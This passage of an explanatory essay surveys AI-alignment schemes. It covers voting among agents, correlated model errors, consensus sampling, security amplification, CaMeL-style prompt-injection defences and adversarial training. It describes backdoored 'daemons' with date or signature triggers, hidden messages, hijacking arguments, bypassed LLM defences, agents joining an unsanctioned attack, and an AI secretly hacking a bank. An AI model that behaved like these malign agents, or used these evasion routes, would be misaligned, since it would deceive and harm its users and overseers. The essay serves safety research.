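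In the earlier example, consulting ten agents multiplies a small failure rate by about ten, and a vote with q at 10 per cent divides it by about three. Roughly two rounds of voting are therefore needed to offset the increase from one round of capability amplification. The scheme makes progress if the amplification round adds more than about twice the ability that a round of voting removes. Two rounds of voting use nine agents instead of one, so a step that needed ten calls to the model now needs about ninety, not counting time spent in discussion.

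The condition would be much easier to meet if good agents always recognised a bad proposal. A vote would then reduce the failure rate from ε to about 3ε², which more than offsets an increase by any fixed factor if ε is small enough. For example, three rounds with ten agents per round together multiply the failure rate by about a thousand. An initial rate of one in ten million would rise to one in ten thousand, and a single perfect vote would then reduce it to three in a hundred million. If the initial rate is above about one in three million, the same sequence leaves the system less reliable than it was at the start.

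Christiano expected real agents to be imperfect at recognising bad proposals, so voting would divide the failure rate by some constant instead of squaring it. He thought his condition was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". The whole procedure would also have to be efficient enough to use in training, and it could not make the system more reliable than the human and the learning method allowed.

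Imitation needs redundancy more than some other forms of distillation do. If a model learns by maximising its overseer's approval, an overseer that fails 1 per cent of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, so training still strongly discourages actions that the overseer would normally condemn. Christiano noted that this kind of training already includes redundancy in a sense, but he thought voting might be necessary if the trained model still made occasional bad decisions, because capability amplification would multiply those too.

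### Failures that depend on the question

Rohin Shah pointed out that the scheme seems to assume a small chance of failure on every input. If a particular question makes an agent very likely to fail, asking three agents makes failure even more likely. At a failure rate of 60 per cent, for instance, two or more of the three will usually be malign, and the group fails about 68 per cent of the time even if q is only 10 per cent.

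An agent that fails on 1 per cent of its decisions might have a 1 per cent chance of failing on any question, or it might always fail on one question in a hundred. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. A vote would reduce it to 0.32 per cent in the first case but would not change it in the second.

Christiano confirmed in the discussion of his proposal that a benign policy has to be benign on every input. He left it to security amplification to deal with policies that fail on a few inputs, by making those inputs harder to find.

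Shah then asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from. If the first agents handle only inputs so small that they always remain corrigible, and amplification preserves this, there should be no failures to remove. If they sometimes fail, he would expect something in the input to cause it. He also suspected that the scheme was a second line of defence against the same problem as worst-case training, and would be unnecessary if that training worked perfectly.

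One plausible source of rare malign behaviour in current systems is the randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Redundancy can help with failures of this kind.

### When every voter is a copy

Another reader objected that combining three identical agents doesn't help. If a model always gives the same response to the same input, three copies will cast the same vote. Random sampling makes the copies differ, but only in behaviour that depends on chance.

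Suppose a 1 per cent risk consists of a 0.1 per cent chance that all the copies fail together, for example because of a daemon in the distilled model, and a 0.9 per cent chance of separate, random failures. With q at 10 per cent, voting cuts the random part to about 0.29 per cent but doesn't change the shared part, so the total is about 0.39 per cent. Further rounds could almost eliminate the random part, but the total would never fall below 0.1 per cent.

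Shared flaws also change the probability that a tree is malign. If training has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a malign model, and that model fills every node, only one tree in a thousand is malign, compared with the earlier figure of two in three. But voting cannot correct a malign tree, because every node in it runs the same malign model.

Copies are roughly equal in ability, as Christiano's scheme requires. Different models are more likely to fail independently, but one of them may be much better at persuading the others, so it is difficult to get both equal ability and independent failure.

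### A million steps without an error

The most impressive recent result for redundancy comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

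Their system used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each step until one answer had k more votes than any other.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

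1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Assuming that all mistakes agree is the worst case, because differing mistakes would split the opposing vote. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a model working without a vote would almost certainly fail to complete a million steps. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it about a 35 per cent chance of success, and a lead of three gives it 99.9 per cent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of five would be enough for a trillion steps.

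Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without error. Before the full attempt, they had run the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. Its mistakes on this task seemed close to independent.

The errors were not completely independent, however. A few steps had much higher error rates than the others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by throwing away answers that were very long or had the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model had become confused. When they kept such answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. They warned that in a long task, even one step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole attempt fail. For harder cases,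 they suggested rewording the question between votes so that the voters don't all get the same unlucky input.

The experiment supports Christiano's hope that redundancy can keep a huge computation reliable, although it avoided most of the difficulties he described. Each step had one correct move, and the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. Every agent had the strategy, and the position of the disks contained everything else it needed to know, so no agent had a private plan that the others might lose. The mistakes were also benign. Meyerson and colleagues suggested that giving agents such small, separate tasks would make it harder for them to collude, but they didn't test this with a malign model.

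They also tried a version in which agents decide for themselves how to split up a problem. It gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers, another task with a single right answer. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether important open-ended problems can be divided into such small steps, and that question remains open.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

On less uniform tasks, language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. In the ranking of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. In the ranking of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

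Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies. This could weaken reliability amplification, because better models may make fewer independent mistakes for a vote to remove. The study compared different models, and copies of one model are unlikely to vary more than these did.

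Two models can choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong on the same questions, but older evidence suggests that models do tend to fail on the same questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each had failed on a random 70 per cent of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been about 0.02. Some of the official answers may have been mistaken, but many of these failures probably depended on the question, as Shah had expected.

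*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote could not identify which model was right. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a group that includes weaker models can do worse than its best member even if their mistakes are independent.

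These were all benign mistakes on questions with known answers. Malign failures could be less correlated if they came from random choices during a run, or much more correlated if they came from a daemon triggered by a particular signal. It would be unwise to calculate a real system's safety from 3εq + 3ε² without knowing which is the case.

### What happens when voters talk first

Christiano wanted the agents to talk before they voted so that honest ones could recognise good proposals. In the million-step experiment, voters did not see one another's answers to the same step. Discussion may improve the agents' judgement, but it also lets them adopt one another's mistakes.

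*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on interacting agents, reports that large models tend to reach near-total consensus and correct hardly any errors, while smaller models stay more independent. It attributes the difference partly to the more coherent and persuasive reasons that capable models give, which make the others more likely to defer. Speaking order also matters, because an early answer can influence all the later ones. If more capable models do defer to each other more, q may rise as models improve, even though each model has become better at judging a proposal alone.

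In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that had been communicating with one another joined an unsanctioned attack. A majority vote offers little protection against behaviour that more than half the voters take part in.

The members of a group could form separate opinions and record their votes before discussing disagreements. But this would bring back the problem of the 99 good answers, because honest agents that have never compared their proposals may not recognise one another.

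### Using the models' probabilities

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine models using the probability that each one gives to a text, without asking them to debate or judge anything. If several models were about equally likely to write an answer, that answer is unlikely to be the work of one malign model.

Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe, though nobody knows which. The method works as follows:

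1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the three models would have written that answer.
3. Divide the average of the two smallest probabilities by the average of all three, and accept the answer with the resulting probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, try again, up to a fixed number of times, R. If none of the attempts succeeds, give no answer.

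If the models give an answer probabilities of 2, 2 and 3 per cent, the method accepts it six times in seven. A malign model might instead have a 30 per cent chance of writing an answer that contains a hidden message, while each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the same answer. The method then accepts that answer about once in 100,000 attempts, even if no reader can see anything wrong with it.

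The proof guarantees that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, however clever the third model is. In Christiano's picture of drawing agents from a bag, if the two aligned agents would never give an unsafe answer, the method reduces q to zero. The group then fails at most about 3ε² of the time, the best result he had hoped for. If even safe models sometimes give unsafe answers, the method doesn't make those failures rarer, and the guarantee allows up to R times as many.

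The main drawback is that the group may return no answer. If each safe model always gives a different one of the 99 good answers, the method will reject them all. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models can overlap very little in what they are likely to write, especially in long answers. Their method also fails if all the models are unsafe on the same input, so they expect it to work better against a hidden trigger in one model than against a prompt that makes many different models unsafe.

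The method also needs models that differ from one another. Three copies of the same model, given the same input, would always assign the same probability to an answer, so the method would accept whatever they wrote.

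## Can a tree be protected from inputs that would hijack it?

Voting does not protect against an argument that would turn any copy of Hugh against the project. Christiano calls such an input an attack in *Universality and security amplification* (2018).

Christiano proposed a remedy, security amplification, on 26 October 2016, six days after his proposal for voting. It means changing how an agent is run so that inputs that make it behave badly become harder to find. He assumed that such inputs always exist for human judgement. People fall for tricks and give in to threats, and the software that collects their judgements has bugs. Models that imitate people or learn to win their approval inherit these weaknesses.

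His plan used the same loop of amplification and distillation, but each round was meant to make the system harder to exploit. The models didn't have to become more capable, because the aim was only to remove weaknesses that came from the human.

If this worked, it would also make search safer, because raters whose blind spots are extremely hard to find could supervise a very large search. Christiano thought this was one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of search without losing alignment.

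### Rare inputs and hard-to-find inputs

Christiano preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, rather than by the share of random inputs that do. Suppose only one input in a trillion makes a node misbehave. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who can try an input, see how the node reacts and adjust the wording might find it in a few hundred attempts. If the search takes exponentially long even for a clever attacker, nobody will come across a bad input in practice.

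Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, which showed that the earlier searches for attacks had been too weak.

Christiano wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If the first system takes D years to attack and each round multiplies the time by c, then after k rounds an attack takes

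D × cᵏ years.

If D is one year and c is 2, ten rounds raise the time to 1,024 years. If each round added a year instead, the total would be 11 years.

Distillation limits this growth. Each new model may have flaws unrelated to human weaknesses, which security amplification doesn't remove. Suppose an attacker could find one of these flaws in 50 years. Five rounds of doubling would bring the difficulty to 32 years, the sixth would bring it to 50 instead of 64, and further rounds would not raise it further.

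Skipping distillation is impractical because if every round makes ten calls to the previous system, a single answer takes ten billion calls after ten rounds. So Christiano still needed informed oversight to make distillation work, and security amplification couldn't protect an overseer from the model it was training.

The method also needs the first agent to be fairly secure. If ordinary questions often make that agent fail, there is little security to amplify. Christiano thought humans were secure enough, because a person's work can be set up so that other people can't reliably exploit them.

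### Reading a sentence without seeing it

Christiano hoped to amplify security through meta-execution, which uses the messages and pointers of strong HCH. No node in it sees the whole input or the whole line of reasoning.

Suppose the input is the sentence "The tunnel is not leaking". The system might handle it like this:

1. The first node receives the question "What should an agent in state A do after receiving input B?" A and B are pointers, and the node opens neither. It passes B to a new node and asks what the input means.
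2. The new node learns that B is a string with a list of characters, C. It asks other nodes to go through C a little at a time and find the spaces. They return the message "the sentence with the list of words D".
3. A separate node looks at each word. One has seen "tunnel" and can answer questions about tunnels. Another has seen "not" and can explain that its word reverses a claim.
4. A further node questions these nodes and builds a representation of the meaning: "the claim that E has property F". E leads to "the tunnel", F leads to "does not have property G", and G leads to "is leaking".
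5. The first node can now ask what to do about a claim of this form, for example whether an inspection can wait. It passes on the pointer without opening everything underneath.
6. To write a reply, the system asks for the first character of the answer, then for the rest of the string. It can turn each character into a code number and work out the number through yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is even.

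The system has read the sentence and acted on it, but no node has seen more than a fragment of it. The whole computation also has a budget of, say, a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and a node has to give part of its budget to any node it consults.

Only the nodes at the bottom see pieces of the raw input. The others see messages from other nodes, which try not to write anything harmful. An attacker therefore has to choose an input that still does harm after the nodes take it apart and rebuild it. For example, most nodes would receive the stirring paragraph that spread through the 1,111-node tree as a set of claims to examine instead of as stirring prose.

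Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. He didn't claim to show that meta-execution would fix them, only that it plausibly might.

### A magic phrase

An agent could have a weakness that nobody knows about, including the agent itself, such as failing badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". A much more capable version might discover it and take precautions, but Christiano wanted a defence that didn't depend on finding each weakness, because an attacker may be smarter than the agent.

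Splitting up sentences keeps a node from receiving the three words of the phrase together, but the node might still combine them when it writes a message or thinks through a problem. In a harder version, merely thinking of the phrase makes the agent fail, so seeing "not playing so" could be enough to cause a failure if the agent guesses the rest.

Christiano suggested that nodes should choose their wording partly at random. If a node has twenty natural ways to express an idea and only one contains the hijacking phrase, an attacker who controls the idea gets the phrase one time in twenty. The phrase will still turn up by accident somewhere in a large computation, but voting can deal with such accidents.

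This defence assumes that the phrase is unusual. If an agent fails whenever it reads "one more", rewording won't help, and Christiano thought it fair to say that such an agent wasn't secure enough to begin with. The defence also assumes that nodes can understand a sentence from its parts, and that the attacker can't predict or steer their random choices.

Breaking every message into single words would be very slow. Christiano expected repeated rounds of amplification to spread out the work. A system could split a thousand-word message into sentences and give each sentence to an agent. That agent could be a group of nodes that splits the sentence into words. The smallest tasks would then get the most careful treatment.

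### An argument that persuades too well

Breaking sentences apart does little against a bad argument that persuades people however it is worded. Christiano worried that some arguments from intelligences greater than ours might convince people of almost anything. At some point the system has to evaluate whether the argument is sound.

Christiano's defence was to judge arguments more abstractly. A node would ask whether conclusion X follows from premises A and B, with pointers in place of all three, rather than read the argument and judge it by intuition. The system would then work out how to answer. Christiano believed that people could find procedures of this kind that were more accurate than direct intuition, and he pointed out that anyone could test this with human volunteers. Ought's later experiments with single steps of an argument weren't encouraging.

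To explain what makes an argument *unreasonably* convincing, Christiano imagined learning in advance that he would hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X. In that case, he might as well believe X immediately. So an evaluation has gone wrong if someone who fully understood how it worked wouldn't think the argument should have persuaded them.

Suppose an argument convinces the tree that the city can stop inspecting its tunnel. Another node goes through a summary of the evaluation step by step and agrees that the tree was right to be convinced. If the conclusion is false, one of the steps may have hidden something too persuasive, and another round can break that step down further. But the summary itself may have misled the node that checked it.

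An attacker's argument could be what mathematicians call a fixed point, something that stays the same however many times a procedure is applied to it. The argument would convince its reader, a summary of the reader's evaluation would also look convincing, as would an evaluation of that summary, and so on forever. An attacker who found such an argument could beat the system after any number of rounds. An attack would therefore never become harder than finding the fixed point, however large cᵏ became.

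Christiano had a hard time thinking of a plainly wrong argument that would survive scrutiny at every level. He suspected that any argument which did so would be "convincing for endorsed reasons", and so might not be a weakness. One possible counterexample is an argument that leads its readers to adopt a bad standard of reasoning, since each summary could lead the next reviewer to adopt it too. Christiano's difficulty in finding an example also isn't very reassuring, because the defence is supposed to work against attackers much smarter than he is.

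### A broken intuition

Some judgements can't be broken down. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to say where the answer came from. Most of these intuitions may be fine, but a few may be very unreliable. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could arrange for an important decision to depend on that reaction.

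He suggested several precautions:

- The system can ask about random variations of the case, with many details changed, so that the answer doesn't depend on one wording.
- Other nodes can look at the question in the abstract and consider whether people's intuitions about such things are trustworthy.
- The system can treat the reaction as evidence to weigh against other evidence. If a thought experiment convinces a node that a certain action is extraordinarily important, this is a good reason to take the action seriously but doesn't settle the matter.
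- It can compare reactions to a whole range of similar cases and draw conclusions from the pattern.

All of this assumes that a faulty intuition can be detected, either because it changes from one version to the next or because it conflicts with something else that people believe. A bias that affects every version in the same way would go undetected. Christiano responded much as he had to the fixed point, saying that if a reaction passes all the checks, it isn't clear on what grounds to call it a weakness. This is reasonable if the aim is to follow human judgement after careful reflection, but less reassuring if people have a consistent bias that their reflection would never uncover.

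### How simple must a question be?

In 2018 Christiano tried to make this idea more precise. He assumed that every question has a measurable complexity, and that a group can split complex questions until it reaches basic ones too simple to split further. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than these basic questions, the group can break any attack into harmless pieces. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on a person, and a group made of groups is even harder to attack.

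To define complexity, he imagined himself picking questions at random, using any strategy that wasn't actively evil. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or think of a larger question and choose one of its sub-questions. If this process produces a question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up about one time in a thousand has a complexity of 10, and one that comes up one time in a million has a complexity of 20.

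A sub-question is simpler than the question it came from if it could also have come from many others. "What interest rate would the city pay on its debt?" could help someone decide about trams, schools or sewers. Suppose every question has N sub-questions, and Christiano uses the sub-question strategy half the time. Then the probability of a sub-question Q′ is at least

(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

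where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to it. Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent if the parent contributes less than 1/2N of that sum. With 16 sub-questions per question, the limit is 1/32. Someone who sees the sub-question should have less than a one in 32 chance of guessing what it is for.

Christiano was certain this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one. But it already shows a tension in the scheme, because the nodes become safer by knowing less about the purpose of their work.

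He also estimated how much testing people could do. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who picked questions at random. A small team could therefore check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin.

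### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders noticed that Christiano's writings described the human in the tree in two different ways. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), he called them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a limited set, and must pass everything else along unread.

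Saunders worked out roughly what Christiano's two numbers would let a node see:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

If a node can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, people could in principle write down the human's response to each one and replace the human with the resulting table. At 30 seconds per response, this would take about 400 years of full-time work, which is long but conceivable. People could then check the node's behaviour on every possible input. Because a table could replace the human, a low-bandwidth tree can do only what someone could do by repeatedly looking up answers in that table.

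The high-bandwidth version is easier to believe in, because developers could build some form of it with existing methods and its nodes could use common sense. But one corrupted node could corrupt others, and Saunders took Christiano to think that such a system would probably become misaligned after enough rounds. The low-bandwidth version requires people to work out in advance how to do difficult thinking in tiny explicit steps. Saunders thought it was a mistake to find the scheme plausible because of the high-bandwidth version and then trust it more because of Christiano's confidence, which was mainly about the low-bandwidth version.

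### What small nodes lose

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a persistent critic of the scheme, used translation to show how limiting each node's input can make the tree less capable. A bilingual person translates well by looking at a whole sentence and using knowledge they can't put into words. If each node sees only a word or two, nobody can use that knowledge, and the translation gets worse.

Christiano accepted this and proposed to split the task anyway. After enough rounds, the tree might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hoped that enough copies could still work out how to learn French, or anything else, from outside sources. This depends on universality, because the copies need a small core of reasoning from which a large group can build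 the rest.

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about whether a tree of small nodes could recognise images. Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about an image that the judge can't see. One player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that an ear has two edges meeting at 60 degrees, and so on until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. The honest player won quite easily, so Christiano thought the tree could probably recognise images too. Dai replied that this works only for differences people can explain. Most of us can tell two similar-looking friends apart in photographs without being able to say how.

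Dai's more serious worry was that corrigibility, like translation, might depend on knowledge that is mostly impossible to spell out. To help someone and leave them in control, a person draws on a lifetime's knowledge of other people. A tree of small nodes might take requests too literally and not notice when a sentence is ambiguous. It could try to learn what it was missing from people outside, but that brings back the original problem. If it learns from them in large pieces, a bad input might corrupt them first, and if it learns in small pieces, it won't get the knowledge it needs. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

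In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of an AI asked to make money that secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know its owner would object. Christiano counted this as incompetence, provided the AI wasn't hiding the theft to avoid being corrected. He didn't expect the small core to understand people well at first, but he wanted it to avoid working against its users from the start and to understand them better as the tree grew.

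Dai then added a note saying that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Christiano thought the misunderstanding was reasonable given the public explanations, and he called Dai's argument a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own current ideas.

Even Christiano's more modest aim may be hard for small nodes to achieve. In *Universality and security amplification*, he describes a tree that asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Together, these innocent-sounding questions make the tree incorrigible, because it maximises an imperfect guess about the user's values. He later suggested asking what to do *given* that the first answer is only a best guess, so that the tree would still have a reason to check with the user. But the node that splits up the task has to know the difference, and a node that sees only ten words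 may not know what the task is.

Saunders suggested that using small nodes, which each see less, may also make it harder for the whole system to detect a malicious input. This would offset some of the security gained at each node.

One possible compromise is to use a high-bandwidth tree once, to design the reasoning core for a low-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth tree would then handle fewer inputs and run for less time, which gives an attack fewer opportunities. One participant objected that a corrupted tree could hide an attack in the design, where it might corrupt the people who checked it. Another replied that a tree of 10¹⁵ nodes might be large enough to produce a good design but small enough to avoid the failures likely in a tree of 10²⁰.

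The Alignment Forum republished the 2016 proposal in early 2019 with an added note from Christiano. He still thought the basic approach to security amplification was plausible, but said it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He gave no reason in the note. Possible explanations include the loss of abilities such as translation and the difficulty of keeping a group corrigible. A later reader who searched the forum LessWrong for the two terms found only one passing mention in three years.

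### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A practical version of the problem became urgent once language models began to read email and use other software. A web page or message can contain instructions addressed to the model, which may follow them as if they came from its user. Some recent defences resemble meta-execution in that they prevent the model that decides what to do from reading the dangerous text.

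The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the engineer's address in the latest meeting notes and send her the tunnel report. CaMeL handles the request in three stages:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts the address and sends the report.
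2. A separate model reads the notes and returns the address. It can't use any tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the report, it checks whether the rules allow that document to go to that recipient.

The planner refers to the notes and the address by name without ever seeing them, much as a node in meta-execution passes on a pointer without opening it. The researchers based CaMeL on established methods in software security and on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, so it is best regarded as similar to Christiano's scheme rather than derived from it.

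In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security. The same kind of assistant without the defence completed 84 per cent. The loss is fairly small, which supports Christiano's hope that a system can work with text its decision-maker never reads. However, the guarantee covers only what the program can do and where the data can go, and it depends on people writing sensible rules.

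CaMeL also loses abilities in a way that Dai would recognise. If the user says "do whatever the engineer's email asks", the planner can't write a suitable program without knowing what the email says. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They recommend building agents for limited purposes because they doubt that general-purpose agents based on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. One of their designs gives each untrusted document to an isolated model that may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and then combines the answers. This is close to meta-execution, except that the agent's builders decide in advance how to divide the work.

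These systems have an easier job than Christiano's tree because they start with a trusted request from a user and mainly need to prevent outsiders from changing the plan. A low-bandwidth tree is supposed to protect its nodes even from the question itself, and to judge whether a persuasive argument is true. CaMeL doesn't attempt this. If the meeting notes falsely claim that the tunnel is dry and the user asks for a summary, the assistant can follow its program perfectly and still report that the tunnel is dry.

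## Can adversarial training remove catastrophic behaviour?

CaMeL limits the damage a language model can do when someone tricks it, but doesn't make the model harder to trick. Christiano also wanted to change the distilled model itself, so that it would never behave catastrophically on any input. The best-known technique for this kind of worst-case training is adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for inputs that make a model fail and the model then trains on them. Researchers already used it to stop faint noise from fooling image classifiers, but Christiano's aim was broader because it covered every input, however unusual.

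### When one failure is too many

In his essay *Learning with catastrophes* (28 May 2016), Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Machine learning systems normally improve by making mistakes and correcting them, which doesn't work if the first mistake is unacceptable.

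He imagined an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can consult an oracle that decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle could be a person who checks the car's behaviour. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so even before any car has moved, the agent can learn not to hit pedestrians. But once the agent is acting in the real world, it can't wait for the oracle's judgement.

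The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the agent's observations were plausible. Without the second condition, the developers might spend all their time correcting the car's behaviour in situations that could never arise.

Christiano measured success by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward the agent earns if there isn't one. Both measures are necessary, because a car could avoid crashes by never leaving the garage. He assumed that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens, and asked the agent to do as well as the best such policy. The agent doesn't have to match a policy that earns more by risking catastrophe.

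### Searching every possible environment

With unlimited access to the oracle, any competent learning method can meet this standard. Before each real episode, the developers would "harden" the agent as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, then return to step 1.

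The real episode begins only when the search finds no catastrophe. The process can't go on forever, because the agent learns from each catastrophic transcript and a competent learner needs a limited number of them. Christiano bounds this number by the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

The search in step 1 is the difficult part. If an environment can show the agent one of ten things at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years, and it would have to start again whenever the agent changed. A real car receives far more information than the agent in this example.

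### The adversarial game

Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second agent that learns where to look. Agent A plays its usual part, while adversary B plays the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Before each real episode, they play as follows:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns to move, which produces a transcript.
3. If the transcript is catastrophic, B has won. A trains on it with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1, and the process returns to step 1.
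4. If it isn't catastrophic, B trains on it with a reward of −1.
5. If the counter is below a chosen number N, add one and return to step 2. Otherwise, begin the real episode.

B gets better at finding A's weaknesses as A learns to remove them. The hope is that if B can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Passing the test is weak evidence if N is small. For example, an agent that loses one game in a hundred will pass a test of 100 games more than a third of the time.

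Christiano also discussed using a red team, a group of people who play the adversary. A powerful AI could do the same job if its developers had reason to trust it. He saw serious problems with adversarial training and didn't think it could work on its own, but he hoped to combine it with other techniques.

### What should the oracle judge?

Rohin Shah thought Christiano's assumption that some policy always avoids catastrophe was fairly strong. Suppose the oracle judges only outcomes and labels as catastrophic any transcript in which the car injures someone. An adversary who can invent any environment could have a pedestrian fall from a bridge onto a parked car. No policy can prevent that, so adversarial training would never end.

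Shah saw two ways to make the problem solvable. The developers could limit what the environment can do, or the oracle could judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. He suspected the second would mean asking whether one could have known that the actions would cause something bad. In that case, he thought, the aim was to make the agent reliably corrigible, which is different from preventing every catastrophe.

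Another reader replied that Christiano's oracle already looks at the agent's decisions, and that an agent responsible for preventing every possible catastrophe would spend much of its effort on that instead of its job. Shah agreed, but thought the essay should have stated that the oracle must tell which catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. This is difficult because the oracle needs to know what the agent knew, which is the problem of informed oversight again.

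Shah had also wondered whether a corrigible agent needed adversarial training, reasoning that even a modestly capable one would know enough to avoid catastrophes. Wei Dai answered that without it, developers might get an agent that seemed corrigible in training but turned malign once people relied on it. Shah found this convincing.

### Failures that testers never find

Christiano himself set out the main objection to adversarial training in February 2018, which is that however hard people test a model, they will probably miss some of its failures. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Finding the first 24 would then take a little over a year, and a thousand times as much testing would find only about ten more. If the model then met a million times as many situations in use as in testing, it would fail in about 20 ways the testers had never seen.

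He also mentioned that adversarial training might converge very slowly or never, but he thought these problems were less likely to be fatal. Shah thought that an adversary with enough extra information about the model could plausibly find every important failure, but that it would be very hard to *know* that it had found them all. Christiano wanted a strong argument as well as a good result.

An idea of Jessica Taylor's, which another researcher wrote up as a mathematical problem, shows how much a good adversary could help. A learner has to choose between several policies, and the designers will tolerate a catastrophe with probability at most τ. If the learner practises on ordinary inputs, the bound on the number of trials grows roughly with 1/τ², because catastrophes hardly ever come up. If τ is one in a million, this factor is a trillion. Now suppose a red team can guess which inputs are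 dangerous, and its guess gives each of them at least 1/a of the probability it should have. By practising on those inputs, the learner can replace 1/τ² with roughly a². If a is 100, the factor is only 10,000. (Christiano suspected that a better analysis would remove the squares.)

This benefit requires the red team's guess to be at least partly right about every policy the learner might choose. If the team assigns zero probability to some dangerous input, no value of *a* is large enough and the guarantee fails. According to the write-up, this condition might be very difficult to meet.

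Sometimes the adversary can identify what would make a model fail but can't produce it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the example of a model that misbehaves when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Extending the blockchain, a public record, takes so much computation that nobody can forge several years of it. One proposed workaround is *relaxed adversarial training*, which lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it.

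The daemon that has the goal of steering tram contracts is easier to catch if its only trigger is a late date, since a tester can put any date on a document. But if the trigger is a published bond price with a valid digital signature from the exchange, the tester can't fake it without the exchange's secret key.

### An overseer who knows more than the model

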